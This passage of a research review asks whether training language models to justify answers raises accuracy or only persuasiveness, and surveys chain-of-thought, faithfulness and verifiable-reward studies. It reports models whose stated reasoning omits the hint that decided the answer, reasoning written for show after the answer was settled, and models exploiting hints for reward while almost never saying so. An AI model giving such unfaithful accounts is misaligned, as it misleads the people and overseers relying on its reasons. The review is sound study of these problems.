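# Whether training language models to justify their answers improves correctness or only persuasiveness

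## What the question asks and how it can be measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time, based on the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A model can answer a question with or without giving reasons, and developers now train many models to give them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in medicine, law and scientific research have come to treat those reasons as evidence for the answer. That practice makes sense if training a model to justify its answers makes them correct more often, but it is dangerous if the training mostly makes answers, including wrong ones, easier to believe.

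Either outcome is plausible. People usually make fewer mistakes when they multiply long numbers on paper than in their heads, and they can also check their written work. Writing out steps might help a model in a similar way, since it uses the steps it has already written to work out the next one. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argued that written steps let a model break a problem into parts and spend more computation on problems that need more steps.

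The opposite worry is that training may teach a model to persuade readers rather than to be correct. If a model earns reward whenever a reader accepts its answer, it can earn more by getting more answers right or by making its answers sound better, and sounding better can work even on questions it doesn't understand. Both can also happen at once. A model might go from 60 right answers in 100 to 70 while the 30 remaining errors become much harder to spot.

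### Three things that go by the name of justification

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. A model can write that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so the pear would float, and then answer no. The reader does not always see this reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, describes training that leads models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

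Suppose instead that the model answers no straight away and mentions density only when someone asks why. The text is then an after-the-fact explanation. It may be word for word the same, but the remark about density cannot have helped produce the answer, because the model had already given it.

An argument addressed to a judge is meant to get the judge to accept the answer. The judge may be a person or a second model, called an AI judge. To argue that pears float, a model might cite their density, but it might also mention that every cook has seen pears bob in a sink, or that any physicist would agree. If assigned the other side, it would argue just as hard that pears sink.

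The position of a text on the page does not always show which of these it is. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for cases in which the model's internal state determines the answer before the model writes the first step. Such a text looks like a chain of thought but functions as an after-the-fact explanation. A chain of thought can also serve as an argument once a reader sees and grades it. Hidden reasoning cannot do so directly, so Zhu and colleagues do not count it as a justification.

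### What each kind of training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. They then train it further to make it useful, using methods that differ in what they reward.

The simplest training method uses examples. Developers collect good replies and adjust the model to make similar replies more probable. Lambert (2025) calls this instruction fine-tuning or supervised fine-tuning in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the examples contain worked solutions, the model learns to write text that resembles a worked solution, but it may or may not also learn to solve the problem.

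Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model generates candidate answers, something assesses them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Three versions of this loop matter for justification, and they differ in how the answers are assessed.

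In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores how well people would like an answer, and then train the language model to raise that score. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. There is no single correct explanation to look up, so the score has to reflect clarity, completeness and helpfulness as well as accuracy. Lambert also warns that the answer people choose is often not a correct one but only the better of those offered, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

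Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judges with an AI judge. Developers can train a reward model on the judge's preferences or have the judge score each answer directly. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A rubric for a science question might require the answer to state the right law and reach the right conclusion, which brings the score closer to a check on correctness. But someone or something still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. Besta and colleagues don't classify AI feedback as a verifiable reward because the signal is a model's judgment rather than the result of an external check.

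Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does use such a check. In another of Lambert's examples, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, writes out its additions and ends with 77. A short program extracts the final number, compares it with the known answer and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests on what the model wrote. The program doesn't evaluate the derivation, so one with two errors that cancel earns the same 1 as a sound one. RLVR therefore rewards a chain of thought only according to the answer it ends with. Developers who want to reward the steps can use a process reward model, which scores intermediate reasoning, but this is usually a trained model, whose scores are again judgments that could be mistaken.

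### Four quantities

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. It is a fact about the answers, whatever anyone thinks of them.

Persuasiveness is how much a justification increases the chance that a reader accepts the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a similar definition, under which an explanation can be fully convincing even if the model's answer is wrong and the explanation misdescribes how the model reached it.

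Discrimination is how well a reader tells right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues mean this when they call a justification good if it exposes the error in a wrong answer and confirms a right one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes reliance from discernment in people who see AI predictions when making decisions. Reliance is how often they follow the prediction, and discernment is how much more often they follow it when it is accurate than when it is wrong.

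A justification is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones the model's answer depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, their word for how convincing an explanation is to people. They complained that researchers often confused the two.

An invented example shows how these quantities can differ. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A reader without an answer key decides which answers to accept, first with no justifications, then with justifications of type A, then with type B. The answers are the same each time. The reader's verdict is correct if they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

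| | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 45 | 20 | 65 | 69% |
| Justification A | 54 | 28 | 66 | 66% |
| Justification B | 54 | 8 | 86 | 87% |

Accuracy is 60 in every row because the answers are the same. With justification A, the reader accepts nine more right answers and eight more wrong ones. Correct verdicts rise from 65 to 66, but anyone who acts on the accepted answers now acts on 28 errors instead of 20. The justification has lowered the reader's acceptance threshold, the amount of support a reader demands before accepting an answer. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. By its standard formulas, a reader who became just lenient enough to accept 54 right answers, without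 getting any better at telling right from wrong, would accept about 29 wrong ones, almost the same as the 28 accepted here.

Justification B also raises the number of right answers the reader accepts to 54, but it lowers the number of wrong answers accepted from 20 to 8. A change in the reader's strictness alone would move both numbers in the same direction, so the reader has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

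Ranking A and B by total acceptances reverses their order. The reader accepts 82 answers with A, 62 with B and 65 with no justification, so training that rewarded acceptance would favour A.

The table does not include faithfulness, which can't be inferred from the numbers either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that explains its decisions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with these explanations because they learn that highlighted punctuation goes with errors, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. A faithful justification can also mislead. A model may base a wrong answer on a false premise and state that premise openly in its justification, and a reader who does not know the premise is false may well accept the answer because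 of it.

### Which designs can measure what

To measure accuracy, researchers change the model's reasoning or its training and compare its answers with a key. It is hard to tell what caused a gain, because writing out steps also lets the model do more computation and may help it access relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues built controls for both. In one, the model writes only a row of dots before it answers. In another, it writes its reasoning after the answer, too late for the steps to contribute. These experiments don't involve readers, so they don't measure how persuasive the reasoning would be.

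Measuring persuasiveness and discrimination requires keeping the answers fixed and varying the text, as in the invented example. If the model wrote a new answer with each justification, a rise in acceptance might only mean that more of the answers were right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, with AI judges that had to check answers against an image. Each judge saw the same answer alone, with a chain of thought, with a plain after-the-fact explanation, and with arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques. Two further conditions tested whether the mere presence of an explanation made a difference, one using empty explanation-like text and the other using reasoning borrowed from another question.

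Such a study needs both right and wrong answers. With only wrong answers, we couldn't tell whether a reader who rejects fewer of them has become more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong. Zhu and colleagues observe that if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer unread is also correct 90% of the time. They therefore sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the verdict was correct without the justification, and weight each group equally. A reader who accepts everything then scores 0.5, no better than chance.

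The useful test of training is to compare the same model before and after, or two copies trained differently, and to record readers' approval separately from accuracy against an answer key. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, the model has learned to please readers in some way other than by being right.

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's workings, by intervening on the model. Readers' ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, since people who could see whether it was faithful would not need it, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it. Cox and colleagues replace the chain of thought with an ellipsis; if the answer stays the same, the model did not need the written steps. They also swap in a chain with a planted mistake, which instead tests whether contrary reasoning can override an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test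 in which experimenters add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the stated reasons have left out something that mattered. These tests are better at detecting unfaithful reasoning than at certifying faithful reasoning, and Jacovi and Goldberg would rather have researchers report degrees of faithfulness than a yes or no.

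Measuring accuracy and discrimination requires an answer key, since somebody has to know which 60 of the 100 answers are right. Persuasiveness and faithfulness can be measured without one. Anyone can count how many answers readers accept, and the stated reasons can differ from the model's actual reasons whether the answer is right or wrong. So for a disputed claim in moral philosophy, a researcher can count how many readers a justification persuades and test whether the model's answer depended on the stated reasons, but has no agreed way to sort the accepted answers into right and wrong.

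## Experiments on a fixed model: adding, removing and altering its reasoning

Without retraining a model, researchers can change what it writes before it answers. They can forbid the reasoning, ask for it, cut it off partway or insert an error, and then see what happens to the answer. These experiments show whether the reasoning makes the model right more often and whether the answer depended on it. They have found that reasoning can change answers without improving them.

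### Where written reasoning raises accuracy

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that a chain of thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, although many people in the field assumed by then that it would help with almost any reasoning problem. The paper drew 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 conference papers, selected from 4,642. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

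The team also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. An apparent exception was a set of MMLU questions about moral scenarios, on which chain of thought also helped. Each of those questions asks for two verdicts at once, and Sprague and colleagues regarded combining them as a symbolic task.

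Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found an even starker contrast when testing three models with and without a chain of thought. Without one, a tight length limit left the models room for little more than the answer. Averaged over the three models, a chain of thought added 60.6 points on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 60.5 on MATH (competition problems), but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Results on HumanEval, where models write short programs, ranged from a gain of 23.2 points to a loss of 28.7 for the smallest model, which Kurtulush leaves unexplained.

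Kurtulush also sorted the GSM8K problems by how many calculations they take. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Calculations needed | Correct, answer only | Correct, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row is based on only 14 problems, but the same model shows a similar decline on MATH. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gap, because a chain of thought still added 59.8 to 65.4 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems.

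### Why the gains concentrate in calculation

The leading explanation is that writing gives a model more steps of computation and a place to store the results. To produce each token, a small piece of text, a language model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token.

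Suppose a shop has 6 boxes of 12 pens, sells 17 pens and packs the rest into bags of 5. To find the number of bags, a model must calculate 72, then 55, then 11. If it has to answer at once, it must do all three steps in a single pass, but if it writes "72" first, the next pass can start from that number. Sprague and colleagues found that a chain of thought helped mainly with carrying out steps like these, and less with planning how to solve the problem. Giving the model's plan to a program built for formal calculation worked better still.

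A theorem also supports the explanation, although it doesn't apply directly to these tests. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a model with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L dependent operations when H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). Here H is the number of attention heads in each layer (the parts that move information between positions in the text), d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per value and n is the length of the prompt. For the smallest of Kurtulush's models, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16, or 57,344. Because the model has 28 layers, the condition would hold only if the prompt's length in tokens were a number with more than 10^34 digits. The theorem therefore shows that a limit exists, but the evidence that ordinary word problems run into one is the fall from 54% to 7% in the table.

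Kurtulush concedes that the experiment can't separate the benefit of storing intermediate results from the benefit of extra computation, because a model that writes more also computes more. The small gains on MMLU and ARC are also hard to interpret, because the models already got 69% to 95% of those questions right without reasoning, which left less room to improve. Those high scores may be partly because the questions appeared in the training data.

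Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) offer a different account in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, arguing that the most important factor is whether the steps all follow the same rule. In their mathematical model, a solver infers rules from worked examples by counting how often one thing follows another. If all T steps of a problem follow one rule, each example shows that rule T times, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. This reduction disappears if every step follows a different rule. They checked this on artificial tasks and simple modular addition, so it is still unclear how well it describes ordinary questions.

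Either account suggests that written reasoning may help little with questions of judgment. Deciding whether a doctor should break a promise to a patient takes knowledge and a sense of what matters, but it seldom involves a long series of operations that each need the previous result, or one rule applied repeatedly. This extrapolates from exam questions, though, and it doesn't apply to all philosophical work. Checking whether a long argument is valid, or whether five principles are consistent, does involve steps that build on earlier ones.

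If written steps help because the model uses them to reach its answer, reasons given after the answer should help much less. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Accuracy was higher than with plain direct answers in 84.6% of 117 comparisons. They attribute the gain to the instruction, which the model reads before it answers, rather than to the justification.

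Most of these gains were small. The reported average of 15.6% is relative, and many of the starting scores were very low. Llama-3.1-8B's score on one mathematics contest, for example, doubled from 1.4% to 2.9%. On GSM8K the same model went from 11.5% to 13.7%. In Kurtulush's study it scored 13.8% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 73.6% when it reasoned first. Telling this model to justify its answer afterwards therefore raised its GSM8K score by about two points, compared with about sixty for reasoning beforehand.

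### Where reasoning lowers accuracy

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six kinds of task on which deliberation makes people do worse. A chain of thought made the models much worse on three of them and had mixed effects on the others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the three that got much worse: judging whether strings fit a hidden grammar after seeing examples, recognising a face among faces that fit the same description, and learning categories that have exceptions. The largest drop, 36.3 points, comes from comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-preview, a model trained to reason before it answers, so reasoning was not the only difference between the two.

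People can often tell which strings fit a hidden grammar but can't say how, and they get worse at it when asked to explain their reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explores whether tests of implicit social bias draw on the same kind of learned pattern. Reasoning reduced the measured bias by up to 91% in some settings, so disrupting learned associations can help. Judgments about particular moral cases might also rest on patterns that nobody can fully state, but these studies did not test that.

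Law is closer to philosophy than grammar puzzles are, because a legal decision needs reasons as well as a result. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,389 Chinese legal documents on insider trading. Legal experts recorded the reasoning in each as a series of items, such as when the inside information arose and who knew of it. The standard prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning, and a second prompt also prescribed the order in which experts would take the issues. Because both prompts asked for reasoning, the comparison doesn't show what would happen without it.

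The experts' order helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4o matched 66.1% of the experts' items with the standard prompt and 71.8% with the experts' order. Most of the models trained to reason got worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65.8% to 58.6%, and QwQ-32B from 65.7% to 55.5%. Lawyers who read the outputs found misapplied legal provisions and invented analysis, which Yu and colleagues blame on forcing these models to depart from their own way of reasoning.

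An AI judge also graded how coherent each analysis was. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 out of 100 for coherence but matched under two thirds of the experts' items. OpenAI's o1-mini matched 72.5% of them but scored only 69.7 for coherence, so a reader who went by coherence alone would have preferred the analysis that matched the experts less. Across models, the two measures tended to rise together, and the judge's grades agreed with those of legal experts 88% of the time. However, the judge was DeepSeek-R1 itself, which may have favoured its own work.

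### Models trained to reason

Kurtulush's three models were not trained to do long internal reasoning. Many newer models are, and some have a setting that turns the reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model.

The clearest departure from the older pattern is in recalling plain facts. Reasoning helps even with questions that have no steps to work through, such as where the band Oasis played their first show. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), it improved Google's Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. Across leading models, 10% to 20% of facts were accessible only with reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two causes. Writing down related facts makes the wanted one easier to retrieve, and the model can also use the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their content.

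Results on other tasks are mixed. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) studied how models label the feelings expressed in a text. Reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when the labels were fine-grained emotions, but it lowered scores in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler versions of the task. Naming an emotion is a judgment rather than a calculation, so reasoning can help with some judgments. On spelling puzzles, *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well on character-level tasks with reasoning on or off.

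Some of the failures look like rationalisation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on questions about what other people believe or want. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer. This could be because harder questions produce longer reasoning, but limiting the length of the reasoning also reduced failures. Models often picked one of the offered options and then justified it. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reach an answer before matching it to the options.

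Reasoning also fails to fix some errors of judgment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 weigh sources. A source with specious numbers influenced their answers about as much as one with plausible methods, whether reasoning was on or off. In three of the four models, reasoning slightly increased the advantage a source gained from a plausible presentation.

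Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can only see whether reasoning changes the verdict. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, from runaway trolleys to germline editing, with reasoning on and off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their yes-or-no verdict on 1% of the scenarios, and Qwen3.5 changed its verdict on 9%, the most of the five. The models more often changed the ethical theory they named to support their verdict, on 9% to 19% of scenarios.

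Reasoning appeared to change the models' justifications more than their verdicts, but some of the difference may be noise, because the named theory varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios when Madur asked the same question three times in the same mode. Claude also wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, too few to test deliberation well. Reasoning brought the models somewhat closer to agreement on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed, but agreement among models is not evidence that they are right.

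### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

A higher score with reasoning doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced the answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several tests of whether they did, using a large chat model made by Anthropic.

One test cuts the reasoning short. The model writes a full chain of thought, usually three to six sentences. The experimenters then keep only the first sentence and ask for the answer, then keep only the first two, and so on. In their illustration, the model has to work out 5! (five factorial) and writes that this is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, which is 120. When the chain stops after the first line, the model answers 50, so the second line affected the answer. If the model had still answered 120, that line would have been an after-the-fact explanation.

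Another test introduces an error into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find what share of all the people have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the altered step.

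The table shows results for five of the eight sets of questions. The last two columns measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning. A score of 0 would mean that the change never altered the answer.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Dependence, reasoning cut short | Dependence, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
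| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and accuracy rose by 15 points. On easy science questions, it had almost no effect. The logic questions show that a justification can affect the answers without making them much more accurate. Those answers depended on the reasoning more than those in any other set except algebra, but accuracy rose by only one point, so the reasoning must have made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

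Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most tasks, and that models depended on it less for easier addition problems. This may mean that a model relies on written steps when it can't manage without them. If so, a model may immediately answer a question that its predecessor had to work through, and then write an explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that measured models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning for show.

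Accuracy did not rise when the experimenters replaced this model's whole chain of thought with rows of dots, so extra computation alone did not help it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes the same result for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but warns that it might not hold for larger models. It did not hold for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, according to the December 2025 post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Answering mathematics problems without reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and this rose to 51% with filler, such as a string of counted numbers, before the answer. Current models can therefore do some useful work that their text doesn't show, and a chain of thought can raise accuracy partly for reasons unrelated to its content.

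### Reasoning from a conclusion already reached

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked how much a model's first inclination shapes the reasons it gives. They split the probability of a given chain of reasoning and answer into two factors, P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R), where Q is the question, R is the reasoning and A is the answer. A prior belief could distort the first factor by affecting which reasons the model writes, or the second by affecting what it concludes from them.

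They estimated a model's prior belief from the probabilities it gave each option when answering directly, and counted the belief as strong if nearly all the probability fell on one option. On commonsense questions, when a model's belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter and included more about the favoured answer and less about why the others were wrong. The reasoning was also more likely to end at the favoured answer, including when that answer was wrong.

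Wan and colleagues examined the second factor by giving a model reasoning, written by another model, for an answer other than its own first choice. Models with strong prior beliefs accepted that answer 38% to 51% of the time, compared with 57% to 83% for models with weak beliefs.

A model is sometimes right to ignore an argument. If it is confident in a correct answer, it should resist reasoning that leads to a wrong one, and the experiment selected arguments for being sufficient to support their conclusion, not for being correct. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the evidence is correlational. Still, the finding fits the accuracy results. With a chain of thought, one of the models, Mistral-7B, rose from 22% to 34% on algebra but fell from 71% to 69% on commonsense questions, where it strongly favored certain answers before reasoning. Disputed questions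 in philosophy may be more like the commonsense questions. A model that already favors one side could then produce a case for that side that reads like an inquiry.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023 to look for influences that a chain of thought leaves out. According to Richard Young's *Lie to Me*, they used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

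In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test on models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would have been misled.

Young extended the test to 12 openly available models, which switched from their original answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. An AI judge found that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5%.

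These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as acknowledgment. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second classification method, which counted certain key phrases as sufficient, put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3%. Models do seem to leave out an influence on their answer often, though exactly how often is unclear.

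By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of cases and never in its answers. Someone who reads only the answer therefore often gets a justification that omits the deciding factor, and may find it more convincing than one that gives a professor's opinion as the reason.

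*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to re-examine one option and find a reason for it that then decides the answer. The stated reasoning would omit what prompted the second look, but the reason it gives would be real. How serious an omission is therefore depends on how the hint influenced the model. Checking for keywords can also overstate faithfulness, because a model may mention a professor whose opinion had no effect on its reasoning.

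### What a fixed model leaves open

None of these experiments changes the rewards that shaped the model. A chain of thought helps with arithmetic because later steps can use earlier ones, but a gain of 60 points before training doesn't show what would happen if a developer began to reward good reasoning. That depends on how the reward is assigned. Training favours chains that end in the right number if a program checks the final number, but if a reader scores how sound the steps look, it favours steps that look sound, whether or not the answer depends on them.

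Chen and colleagues also ran some experiments that involved training. By Young's account, rewarding models for their final answers made them somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Past training also complicates the accuracy comparisons. Developers have already trained most current models to write out their reasoning, so banning it forces the models to answer in a less familiar format. This may lower their accuracy under the ban and so exaggerate the measured gain from reasoning. To find out what a model learns from being trained on reasons, researchers have to vary the training itself, for instance by training one copy of a model on sound explanations and another on corrupted ones.

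## Training on explanations when the right answer is known

Developers who have an answer key can use it to choose which of a model's explanations to train on. Accuracy gains from this training are genuine, because developers score the answers against the key, however convincing the explanations sound. It is less clear that good reasoning causes the gains, since an explanation with flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer by luck and be chosen for training.

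### Keeping the reasoning that ends in the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed an early method of this kind, the self-taught reasoner (*STaR*). They had thousands of questions with answers but only about ten worked explanations. They prompted a model with those explanations to write a chain of thought and an answer for every question. They kept the chains that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on them, and used the improved model to attempt all the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

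The model learns nothing this way from questions it keeps getting wrong, so for those the experimenters revealed the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the hint that "grocery cart" is correct, the model explains that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout. The experimenters left the hint out of the training data, so an explanation written after the answer was known became an example of how to reason towards an answer.

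The base model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, it got 60.0% right after training on answers alone. The self-taught version got 68.8%, or 72.5% with the hints. The latter score was about as good as that of a model 30 times larger trained on answers alone. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 10.7%. However, the answer-only model wrote no reasoning when tested, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation that writing allows.

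The filter also lets bad reasoning through. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest. If each question has five options, about 12 guesses will be right, so about 12 of the 52 chains that pass the filter will be unsound. If the questions are yes-or-no, about 30 of 70 will be unsound. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor explanations, and they do not solve the problem of filtering these out. Some of their model's correct answers came with an argument that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it, with no reason given for the second claim.

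Training on faulty reasoning seemed to hurt performance. When the experimenters increased the randomness of the model's attempts, more attempts reached the right answer through faulty steps, and models trained on them did worse. On addition problems, the written working degenerated into nonsense and the model stopped improving.

Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's, and 74% more likely to prefer it to one written by a person. Zelikman and colleagues don't conclude from this that the model explains as well as people do, since good human explanations are hard to collect. All the answers were right, so the ranking doesn't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone spot a wrong one. According to *EpiCaR*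 (2026), this kind of training often harms calibration, so the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

### From the self-taught reasoner to reinforcement learning

Zelikman and colleagues showed that their filter approximates a form of reinforcement learning. For a question x, let r be the reasoning the model writes, ŷ its answer and y the correct answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the direction in which training should move the model is the average, over its attempts, of

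1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x).

The first factor is 1 or 0, so it removes every failed attempt, just as the filter does. The second is the change that would make this reasoning and answer more probable.

RLVR, which rewards answers that a program has checked, applies the same idea continuously and on a larger scale. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes the usual reward as a fixed amount for a matching answer plus a smaller term for correct formatting. The dominant algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also learns from failures by comparing attempts at the same question. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. In the basic version, every token in an attempt receives the same score, so a mistaken step in an attempt that reaches the right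 answer gets as much credit as the sound steps.

Such training can still favour sound reasoning if sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training finds the correct sequence of steps when this advantage is large enough. The number of training rounds needed grows with the square of the number of steps. If the starting model is poor, it may make errors after correct early steps so often that those steps bring little reward, and training may settle on a worse method.

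*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that standard, RLVR helped whether the model had one attempt at each question or as many as 1,024, and the improvement began early in training. But *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a large gap between right answers and right solutions in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. When only the answer counted, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest kept rising with more attempts. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the score was much lower and levelled off by about 64 attempts. RLVR can therefore produce more sound solutions while many right answers still come from faulty reasoning.

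The reasoning behind correct answers is worst on hard questions. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) sampled 100 questions at each level of difficulty and had an AI judge grade the reasoning behind the model's correct answers. The reasoning was worse on questions that the model had rarely solved before training, and on the hardest questions it stayed poor throughout training. In one case the model began with a correct analysis, made serious mistakes when listing the possible cases, and still reached the right answer. On hard questions, readers are also least able to work out the answer themselves and most likely to rely on the stated reasons.

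*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors. It found that RLVR improved performance by changing which outputs the models produced, while leaving those representations largely unchanged.

### Training on scrambled and mismatched reasons

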